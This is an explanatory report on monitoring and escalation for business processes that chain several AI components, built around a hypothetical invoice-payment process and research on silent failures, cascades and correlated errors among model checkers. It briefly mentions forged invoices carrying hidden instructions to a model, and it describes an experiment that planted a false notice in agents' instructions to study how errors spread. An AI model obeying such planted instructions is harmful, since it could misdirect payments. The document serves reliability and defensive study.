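# Monitoring and escalation for business processes that combine several AI components

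## What does it mean to monitor a process built from several AI components?

A combined AI process is a business process in which two or more AI components pass work to one another. An insurer might use one model to read a claim form, a search program to find the policy, and a second model to draft the decision. Engineers call the technical part of such a process a compound AI system. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, use the term for large language models that work together with retrievers (programs that search a store of documents), agents (models that act by calling other software), tools and orchestrators. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) adds explicit control logic to the definition. This is ordinary code that determines which component handles an input, what context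 it receives and how the results are combined. This code can be wrong even when every model works correctly.

A component is any part of the process with its own inputs and outputs. A boundary is the point where one component's output becomes another's input.

Processes of this kind are already common. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that 59% of the deployed systems coordinated more than one model. They analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Because they recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, the figure represents early adopters better than businesses in general.

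Monitoring a process built from several AI components means measuring it repeatedly while it does real work. A monitor is any repeated measurement that can raise an alarm, which is a signal that the measurement has crossed a limit set in advance. A chart of the share of invoices on hold, for example, can serve as a monitor only if someone has chosen a limit for that share.

### An invoice process with five steps

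A hypothetical but ordinary accounts-payable process handles 10,000 invoices a day. A document reader turns each scan or PDF into fields such as supplier, amount and bank account. A retriever finds the matching contract and purchase order. A language model compares the three documents and proposes to pay the invoice, hold it or query it with the supplier. A fraud scorer rates the risk of the payment, and an agent with access to the company's bank account makes the payment.

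Suppose each step is right on 99% of cases. The chance that all five are right on a given invoice is 0.99^5, or about 0.951. About 4.9% of invoices, or 490 a day, would therefore have an error in at least one step. A team that checks only its own step would count just 100 errors a day. For the whole process to reach 99%, each step would have to reach about 99.8%.

The calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that all five steps must be right for the invoice to come out right. Reliability engineers call this a series system. *System Reliability*, a TU Delft textbook chapter for civil engineers, compares it to a chain that breaks when any link fails. This assumption is slightly too strict for real processes. The fraud scorer may stop a payment after the reader gets the account number wrong, and the wrong purchase order will sometimes still lead to the right decision.

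The other assumption is that errors are independent, so an error by the reader doesn't change the chance of an error by the retriever on the same invoice. The number of invoices that go wrong each day could range from 100, if all five components always failed on the same invoices, to 500, if no two ever failed on the same one. The estimate of 490 is therefore close to the worst case for this arrangement, though dependence does far more damage where one component is supposed to check another. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence.

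The 490 errors also vary in severity. Some are needless holds that annoy a supplier for a day, and some are payments to the wrong account. These errors are the baseline for a normal day, when nothing has broken.

### Why testing before launch falls short

A sensible company would test all this before giving the agent access to the bank account, but a modest test may not measure failure rates precisely enough. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the testers see. Good components produce few. In a test of 200 invoices per step, a component that is right 99% of the time should make about two errors. One that is right 98% of the time should make about four, but nearly one time in four it will make two or fewer, so the company could easily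 miss the difference. Five components at 98% would get about 960 invoices a day wrong, roughly double the baseline.

A larger test would fix that, but its result would still become outdated. According to Pan, Hong and Xie, a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence, and the evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. In a process that combines several AI components, the conditions rarely stay the same for long.

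Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the components or the relation between them that alters how well the process works. Inputs change first, for example when a large supplier redesigns its invoice or the company starts buying in a country that writes decimals with a comma. Researchers have paid drift little attention. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers on the validation of AI agents by their main concern and put 105 under behaviour but only 14 under validity over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts show where the research effort went but are little guide to its quality.

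A company that rents a language model usually requests it by name, and the supplier can change the model without changing the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. In the clearest case, DeepSeek kept one name for nineteen months across ten documented releases. The study covers only public disclosure, so a large customer might learn more under contract.

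Providers do seem to change their models without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an experiment that queried 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which customers reach a model) every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities the models gave to a single next word. It found 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. A shift in word probabilities may not alter any payment decisions, but it can, even when an upgrade improves the model on average. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points to earlier research on "negative flips", specific tasks on which a newer model does worse than its predecessor even though its overall score is higher. One team that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed kept old models running beside the new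 ones because upgrades could break its workflow.

The output can vary even when the inputs and the model are fixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. Where the model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in word choice, to zero. Rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers still produced variation. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while four successes out of five give 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest, from mid-2026. The tasks were longer than a choice between pay, hold and query, so an invoice decision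 probably varies less. But if a company runs each invoice only once in a launch test, it cannot know whether a second run would have given the same answer.

A process built from several AI components should be measured as a whole after launch. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of operation in a large enterprise, where speed and error rates for each model failed to reveal problems in the overall system. A model could meet its own service target and still make the full chain miss its target. Wrong answers are harder to spot than slow ones because a process can produce them while passing every technical health check. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) write that these silent failures go unnoticed at the boundaries between components, where ordinary health checks take no measurements.

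### Two kinds of escalation

Companies use the word "escalation" for two things. Case escalation sends a single decision to a human reviewer before, or instead of, automatic execution. For example, when an invoice lists a new bank account for an existing supplier, a clerk phones the supplier before the company pays. Process escalation refers a problem with the whole process to people who can change, limit or stop it.

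Correcting individual cases does not fix the component that causes the errors. If the document reader starts to misread amounts on invoices from one country, reviewers may correct every affected invoice that reaches them. The document reader will keep misreading the rest, because reviewers can hold an invoice but have no authority over the software. Somebody has to notice that the corrections share a cause and tell the person who can switch the document reader off.

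Case escalation also affects what counts as an error. Pan, Hong and Xie treat it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. By that rule, an invoice that the language model rightly refers to a clerk does not belong among the 490. But a process that referred every invoice would have no errors and save no work, so the number of referrals has to be reported alongside the number of errors.

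A person can oversee the process in two ways. An approver must agree to each proposed action before it happens. A supervisor lets the actions go ahead, watches counts, samples and alarms, and steps in when something looks wrong. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the required reliability depends on this choice, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Most builders have so far kept agents under close human oversight. In the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened.

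High volume, however, makes it impractical for people to approve every invoice. At one minute each, approving 10,000 invoices takes about 167 hours, or a full working day for about 21 people. A company that automated accounts payable to save labour will not hire them, so it will have people approve a small share of invoices and supervise the flow of the rest. Approvers may also miss errors, and this calculation doesn't show how many.

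### What two older disciplines contribute

The measurements come from reliability engineering, where a failure rate is the number of failures relative to exposure, the amount of work done. Pan, Hong and Xie show why exposure matters using 479 reports from four developers of self-driving cars, each recording a moment when a test car left autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by raw counts gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. For invoices, the equivalent is errors per thousand processed, since 490 errors on a quiet day mean a higher error rate than 490 at the busy end of a quarter.

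Redundancy is the discipline's standard remedy for unreliable parts. If the company ran a second document reader beside the first, and a misreading got through only when both made it, then 100 misreadings a day would fall to one (0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000). This again assumes that errors are independent, but two readers built on the same base model may well make the same errors.

Engineers also distinguish the time it takes to detect a fault from the time it takes to repair it. When a process acts on its own, slow detection often causes most of the financial loss. Each day a fault stays hidden, it can affect another 10,000 invoices, even if the repair itself is quick.

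Operational risk management comes from banking, where banks and their supervisors define operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events. It assigns each risk a named owner and a limit, and it includes reporting to management on key risk indicators, which are measures that warn of rising exposure before a loss occurs. If an engineer reported an error rate of 4.9% in the invoice process, a risk manager would ask how much money that puts at stake, who is responsible for it, and at what level that person must act.

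The two ways of counting can disagree, because one large payment to a fraudster may cost more than a year of needless holds. Pan, Hong and Xie combine them by treating risk as roughly the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. That product can still obscure a rare disaster among many harmless days, which is why Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately instead of including it in their overall reliability score. In their customer-service tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is close to the mistake an accounts-payable department would fear.

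### How monitoring stands in practice

The fullest account of how organisations cope with all this is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a US government report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (March 2026). They wrote it for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first had 33 federal experts, the second had 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry, and the third had 157 people from a NIST consortium. The staff also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

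The result is a scheme of six monitoring categories. The right-hand column applies each to the invoice process.

| Category | What it measures | In the invoice process |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of invoices with the right outcome |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | Response times and outages at each of the five steps |
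| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Whether clerks understand why the model proposed a hold |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Forged invoices with hidden instructions to the model |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and internal rules | Record-keeping and payment deadlines |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects further downstream | Small suppliers who go short of cash after wrongful holds |

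The practice that participants described was much less tidy than these categories. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted thresholds for deviation that would trigger a review. The invoice process's baseline of 490 is an assumption. A real company would have to measure its baseline before it could set a sensible limit for an alarm.

Measuring the true error rate requires ground truth, a trustworthy record of the right answers. Such records are scarce, late or expensive, according to both participants and papers. In accounts payable, for example, an underpaid supplier will complain within weeks, but an overpaid one may never report the mistake. The usual solution is to have people check a random sample of finished cases, called an audit sample, to estimate the error rate. This takes staff time for as long as the process runs.

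Logs were another problem, because the parts of a distributed system keep separate records. If the reader, the language model and the fraud scorer come from three vendors and each files an invoice under its own reference number, nobody can trace a bad payment to the step that caused it. The problem remained a year after the workshops. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Several parties hold the records and do not share them, and keeping every step would cost too much anyway. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies log selectively and monitor most heavily where an error does the most harm. Their paper is an opinion article and does not test the idea.

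The NIST document has limits as evidence. The organisers asked for gaps, barriers and concerns, so a company whose monitoring worked had little occasion to say so. The organisers also took notes instead of recording the sessions, and the number of remarks on a topic does not measure how many organisations have the problem. The literature review stops at June 2025. The document establishes that experienced people in government, industry and research lacked agreed methods, but it does not test any method that might help them.

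One participant complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". In the invoice process, for example, an alarm could correctly go off because the share of held invoices has halved overnight, but the analyst who receives it might not know whether she is allowed to stop the agent from paying. If the process runs around the clock, about 400 more invoices go through in the hour she spends finding out.

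## How do combinations fail when every component looks healthy?

Paul and Nandy describe two silent failures at the boundary between a retriever and a language model. Both began with a routine rebuild of the retriever's index.

The retriever uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. An embedding model computes one list for every contract and purchase order in advance, and the retriever keeps these lists in its index. When an invoice arrives, an embedding model turns it into a list too. The retriever compares this list with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. It then passes on a fixed number of the highest-scoring documents, perhaps five, even when none of them is a good match.

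In one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a newer embedding model, while the software that encoded the queries kept using the old one. Each embedding model turns text into a list of numbers in its own way, so comparing lists from two different models is close to worthless. The average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned the usual number of documents, but they were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

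The other failure lasted eleven days. A rebuild changed how the system normalised its embeddings, and about 40% of the retrieved documents were then irrelevant. Answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on F1, a score between 0 and 1 that drops when answers are wrong or incomplete. Paul and Nandy do not fully explain why. Normalising usually means scaling every embedding to the same length, and cosine similarity ignores length, so rescaling alone should not change the results. The failure would make sense if the search software used a common shortcut, taking the dot product of two embeddings without dividing by their lengths, which gives the correct cosine similarity only when every embedding has length 1.

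The same fault might occur in the invoice process. A job rebuilds the contract index overnight. In the morning, a cleaning firm sends an invoice with an hourly rate above the one in its current contract. The document reader extracts every field correctly. The retriever returns five documents but ranks last year's contract, which allowed a higher rate, first. The language model finds the charge within the agreed rate and proposes payment, with a clear explanation. The fraud scorer rates the risk as low because the supplier, bank account and amount all look familiar, and the agent pays the invoice.

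Every component responded on time and in the right format, and the bank accepted the payment. When the contract is obviously the wrong one, the model will propose a hold instead of a payment, so a rise in holds may be the only outward sign. About 110,000 invoices would go through in eleven days.

Testing the five components separately would not have caught this. Mirto and colleagues call the problem a decomposition mismatch. Conventional testing relies on evidence about components and a limited set of their interactions, while agent systems often fail because of how the parts work together.

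### How common silent failures are

Paul and Nandy collected 150 incident reports, 97 from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies that ran such systems. Two researchers coded each report independently and arrived at 23 failure modes, which they grouped by where the failure started. Retrieval accounted for 38 incidents, text generation for 31, external tools for 29, orchestration for 28 and component integration for 24. Stale or mismatched indexes were the most common single mode, at 10.7% of incidents.

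Silent failures made up 51% of the incidents. Teams took 4.2 days on average to detect one, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. A process that receives 10,000 invoices a day around the clock would take in 42,000 invoices in that average time, compared with about 83 in 12 minutes.

The true gap may be even wider. The collection includes only incidents that had a documented root cause and either visibly affected users or triggered a call to the engineer on duty. It therefore omits silent failures that nobody ever found, so 4.2 days is probably too short. The effect on the 51% is harder to judge, because the criteria also exclude small crashes that the software recovered from by itself.

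There are other reasons to treat the figures as rough. The 53 company incidents come from a small number of organisations, and most of the open-source ones concern two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The study appeared as a workshop paper at a machine-learning conference. It has no measure of exposure, so it shows how incidents divide among types but not the failure rate per thousand cases. A company can reasonably conclude that silent failures are common and slow to surface, but it should not use 51% or 4.2 days to plan its own process.

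One anecdote in the paper cannot be right as printed. A confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly passed from a Python program to a TypeScript one and came back as 0.85000000000000001, which failed an exact equality test and caused the system to drop 23% of its results. Both languages normally store such numbers in double precision, where neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The two printed numbers differ by only 10⁻¹⁷, so they are stored as the same number and pass the test. A similar fault could occur if one component used single precision, which turns 0.85 into about 0.85000002. The mistake does not affect the counts, but it is a reason for caution about the details of individual incidents.

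### Cascades, formats, retries and updates

A cascade is a fault in one component that spreads to the components after it or grows in them. Paul and Nandy found cascades in 34% of the incidents they studied. Some cascades spread through delays. When an external tool responds slowly, the orchestrator keeps the unfinished task in memory, and other requests queue behind it. In eight of ten timeout incidents, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes. Engineers have a good chance of noticing this because everything slows down at once.

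A cascade of wrong content is harder to notice. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later stages did not check whether the evidence from the earlier ones had any substance, and the chain still gave a confident answer. Similarly, if the scan of an invoice is blurred, the document reader could guess a digit and pass on the amount without flagging any doubt, and every later component would treat the guess as a fact.

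Mismatched formats cause both obvious and hidden failures. *MASLab* (2025), a shared code base for comparing multi-agent systems, gives an example of the obvious kind. One of the systems needed its language model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, format errors made up 57% of the system's failures on a mathematics benchmark and 53% on a general-knowledge benchmark. These errors were easy to see because each one left the system without a final answer.

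Hidden format errors pass every structural check. If the document reader copies "1.250" from a German invoice as text, the payment agent may read it as €1.25 when the supplier meant €1,250. Both are valid amounts. In 22% of Paul and Nandy's incidents, the output was correctly structured but had the wrong meaning.

Retry loops start from the sensible rule of trying again when a call fails. In one incident, a tool returned malformed data, and the orchestrator kept retrying because its rules did not list malformed data among the errors that retrying cannot fix. It also did not lengthen the pause between attempts, and it ran up $2,400 in charges over a weekend. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed agents that includes runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets.

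Retries can also repeat an action that has already succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a service that completed a database change and then closed the connection without replying. When every request carried an identifier, the service recognised all 96 repeated requests and made no change twice. Without identifiers, some retries duplicated the change. Similarly, if the bank's reply goes missing, the payment agent could pay the supplier twice.

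An unannounced supplier update can trigger any of these failures. Suppose the rented language model has always answered "pay", "hold" or "query", but after an update it sometimes writes "on hold". If the control logic checks for the exact word "hold" and treats any unfamiliar answer as approval, the company will pay invoices the model marked "on hold". This can happen even if the update improved the model's judgement. Paul and Nandy's closest categories are breaking changes in a tool's data format and a worsening in the format of a model's output, with eight incidents each. They do not report how many of these 16 began with an outside supplier.

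### How errors spread between agents

Incident reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 traces (step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did) from seven multi-agent frameworks. They identified 14 failure modes. System design accounted for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and verification for 23.5%. Agents assigned to check work often did so superficially, for instance by confirming that a program compiled without testing whether it worked.

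Cemri and colleagues used a language model to assign most of the labels, so the percentages depend on the accuracy of the same kind of system they were studying. Their scheme also covers less of a business process than Paul and Nandy's, because it describes how agents collaborate and leaves out stale indexes, slow tools and number formats. It would do little to help a company explain why its language model was working from the wrong contract.

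In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far one error would spread in six multi-agent frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice or repeating it, even in set-ups with a reviewer or a quality-assurance role.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. Two of the frameworks have a star shape, with a manager that passes work to several workers. An error that started with the manager reached all the agents, while one that started with a worker had an infection rate of 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

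Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t. Then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

Here β is the chance in one round that an agent with the error passes it to an agent that reads its output, and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it. The product runs over all agents j whose output agent i reads, and the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them passes the error to agent i. While few agents have the error, it spreads to more of them if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ. ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its connections feed back on themselves.

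The invoice process runs in one direction, so its ρ(A) is zero and an error cannot multiply in this way, but it can still reach the end. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 for chain-shaped workflows. If each of the four boundaries in the invoice process let an error through with that probability, 0.92⁴, or about 72%, of the document reader's errors would reach the payment. If the company filed paid invoices in the retriever's index as precedents, the process would contain a loop, because one wrong payment could serve as evidence for the next. In a single loop ρ(A) is 1, so an error grows whenever β exceeds δ.

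The experiment probably overstates how easily ordinary errors spread, because the planted notice was part of the models' instructions, which language models learn to follow. In a separate test in the same paper, false claims that arrived as plain messages seldom survived into the final result, though in one combination of framework and task they did so 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues also report that more contaminated work builds up when correction is late. Agents had produced 1.0 rounds of it when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 when it came at step 6. This increase is largely expected, since a later correction always has more history behind it, and it does not show whether the correction worked.

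### Common-cause failure

Reviewers let errors through in both sets of experiments. A reviewer can miss an error because it checks too little, or because whatever misled the previous component misleads it too. Reliability engineers call the second case a common-cause failure, which Rausand defines in *Common Cause Failures* as the failure of two or more items within a specified time because of a single shared cause. In machinery, the cause may be heat, vibration or bad maintenance. For two AI components, it may be a shared base model, shared training data, or an ambiguous contract or blurred scan that both read.

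The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, it attributes a share β of a component's failures to the common cause and the remaining 1 − β to independent causes. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the equation for spreading errors.)

Suppose the company adds a checking model that reviews every invoice before payment and misses 10% of errors. If its misses are independent of the original errors, 49 of the 490 daily errors get through. Now suppose that 30% of the errors have a cause that also blinds the checker. It misses all of those, and 10% of the rest:

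0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

About 181 errors a day get through, almost four times as many. Adding another checker with the same blind spot helps little, as the table shows. The table assumes that each checker independently misses 10% of the errors outside the blind spot.

| Share of errors with a common cause (β) | Errors a day that pass one checker | Errors a day that pass two checkers with the same blind spot |
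|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49 | 5 |
| 10% | 93 | 53 |
| 30% | 181 | 150 |
| 50% | 270 | 247 |

At a β of 30%, adding more of these checkers can't bring the errors below 147 a day, because 147 of the 490 errors (0.3 × 490) share the cause. With one checker, reducing β from 30% to 10% removes more errors than adding another checker does.

A careless test can hide the problem. If the company plants random typing errors in old invoices and the checker catches 90% of them, the test measures the 10% miss rate but not β, because planted typos are unlikely to resemble the cases that mislead both models.

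### Independent programmers made the same mistakes

In industries such as nuclear power and rail, engineers usually estimate β from a checklist of design and maintenance practices. The evidence for software is more direct and began with a 1986 experiment on N-version programming, a method some engineers had proposed in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each result. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, working from the same specification and without communicating with each other. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million test cases and reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that the programs were individually very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they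 would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They varied the agent software, the model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry test of 200 cases. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The mistakes clustered in a few places. For example, to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs, written by different agents in different languages, calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that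 contains them.

Majority voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million cases was 131, compared with 387 for single programs. But one very bad program, which the other two in a group can outvote, caused more than half of all the single-program failures. The average for the remaining 47 programs was about 173. When two programs in a group shared the circle mistake, the majority answer was still wrong, and the worst groups failed 419 times. Redundancy therefore protected well against faults unique to one program, but gave very little protection against the shared circle mistake.

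### How far language models share errors

Developers train language models on overlapping data, and the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This affects any model that judges another's work, because it tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

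The models' errors overlapped even more on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting provides no way to tell which one.

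If k judges tend to make the same errors, with an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

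Kohli's reference answers were the majority opinions of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Invoices contain fewer sentences that people read differently, but contracts contain many.

Newer models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well leading models from three providers could pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. If two judges have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation r, the chance that one errs when the other has erred is e + r(1 − e). With e at 8% and r at 0.56, the second model would miss about 60% of the first one's errors, while a company that saw only the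 92% accuracy would expect it to miss 8%. The estimate is uncertain because the sample had 400 pairs of answers, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.68.

Switching to another model family or provider lowers the correlation between models only a little, or not at all. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured this on mathematics and science questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured it among 17 models that answer questions about images, so it is the closest evidence for document readers. Together, those 17 models provided less information than three independent models would.

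| Source | One model, repeated runs | Same family or provider | Different families or providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *Hidden Clones* | not measured | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | not measured | 0.40 | 0.42 |

### When a different model adds protection

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checking by a model from another family tends to help more than self-checking, and that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Stronger models were worse at checking themselves but better at checking other families. Strong models have also been found to share many errors, so a checker from another family can do better than self-checking and still be far from independent.

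The amount of protection depends on how differently the two models err, and the developer's name is a poor predictor of that. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The gain from a second stage was largest (10.0 percentage points) when its errors were least similar to the first judge's, and smallest (3.0 points) when they were most similar. The comparison covers only six arrangements. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Their six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised that to 3.8. However, three leading models alone gave the most accurate majority vote, because the small models made many more errors.

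Giving a check an independent source of data can prevent more unsafe approvals than giving it a different model. Zheng and colleagues had agents propose actions such as restarting a job or changing a database, some of which were unsafe because the agents had read outdated information. Two checks had to approve each action. When both checks used the same model and read from the same data source as the agent, they approved 74.2% of the unsafe actions. Using a different model for one check reduced this to 62.9%. Giving one check an independent source instead reduced it to 33.3%, and doing both reduced it to 22.9%.

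They also ran a version that replaced the models with simple rules whose errors were independent by design. Two such checkers still approved 65.9% of unsafe actions when they read the shared source. Independent reasoning helps little when both checkers start from the same wrong facts. In the invoice process, a second language model that receives last year's contract from the same retriever will probably approve the same overcharge. Checking the hourly rate against the purchasing department's own records is more likely to catch it. Likewise, comparing the bank account on a forged invoice with the account on file will reveal a mismatch that a second reading of the invoice would miss.

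The size of that effect may not carry over to other settings, because the checking models were small and Zheng and colleagues designed the faults themselves. On questions about financial reports, the advantage disappeared. One checker rejected everything, and the other approved 17% of wrong answers with the corrupted shared table and 20% with a correct independent one. An independent source helps only if the checker can interpret it and its errors are independent of the other sources' errors. When all the sources were out of date, two different models with separate sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions.

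*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation between a model and its checker directly and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes. A company that rents its models may not know when they change, so it would also have to repeat the measurement on a fixed schedule.

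## Which measurements reveal drift or failure?

The invoice company needs to know how many invoices its process gets wrong, but no system reports that number. On any given day, the company can only measure things that tend to change when payments go wrong. The table lists seven of them, starting with the one furthest from real harm. The delays and costs in the table are rough estimates for a process of this size.

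| Measurement | In the invoice process | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | Response times and failed calls at each step | Minutes | Little, since standard tools collect it |
| Input distributions | Share of invoices by country, language and amount | Hours to days | Little |
| Boundary checks | Whether the contract's dates cover the invoice date | Seconds | Engineers' time to write and maintain rules |
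| Known-answer cases | Old invoices with a settled outcome, run through the live process | Hours | Preparing and renewing the cases |
| Model-graded quality | A second model marks each decision right or wrong | Minutes to hours | One more model call per invoice |
| Audit samples | Clerks check random finished invoices | Days to weeks | Staff time |
| Late outcomes | Supplier disputes and reversed payments | Weeks to months, or never | The money already lost |

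### Service health and inputs

Service health means response times, failed calls and server load. Service health monitors catch a crashed document reader or a slow bank connection. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor at Microsoft that raises an incident when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. At one step of the invoice process, that would be about 17 failures among 417 invoices. The monitor would not have caught the outdated contract index, because no call failed.

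In the same study, engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Monitors for the generative AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned bad answers or its content filter malfunctioned, and reports of bad answers often came from users. Immaturity may explain part of the gap, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

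*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a higher detection rate for more recent incidents. Of 156 incidents from April to June 2025, monitors detected 115, or about 74%, before customers reported them. The two studies count differently, so the higher rate does not prove that monitoring improved. Both also leave out faults that nobody found. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collects publicly documented AI incidents, and 19 of its 36 verifiable incidents were silent. Infrastructure failures were discovered within minutes or hours, while the slowest class took months to discover.

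Input monitoring compares the current mix of invoices with the mix in a reference period. If Polish invoices rise from 1% to 6% of the total, the document reader is working on layouts that the company may have barely tested. The company can also compare decisions with the reference period, for instance by tracking the share of invoices on hold. Neither comparison requires knowing the right answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and industry sources, describes drift in inputs and predictions as a stand-in for accuracy when true labels are missing.

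A change in the inputs is a weak indicator of errors. The mix of invoices may change every December without causing any errors, and errors can rise while the mix stays the same. For example, if the purchasing department renegotiates its contracts to include delivery in the price, invoices that still charge for delivery are now wrong, even though they look the same as before. Researchers call this concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, of which only two monitor concept drift, the lowest number for any property.

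### Checks at the boundaries

Boundary checks test what one component passes to the next. Paul and Nandy describe mismatched embedding models that were discovered on the ninth day. A daily chart of average retrieval similarity would have revealed the mismatch on the first. The chart would be little use if the retriever picked last year's contract, because that contract closely resembles this year's. A rule that the contract's dates must cover the invoice date would catch that error.

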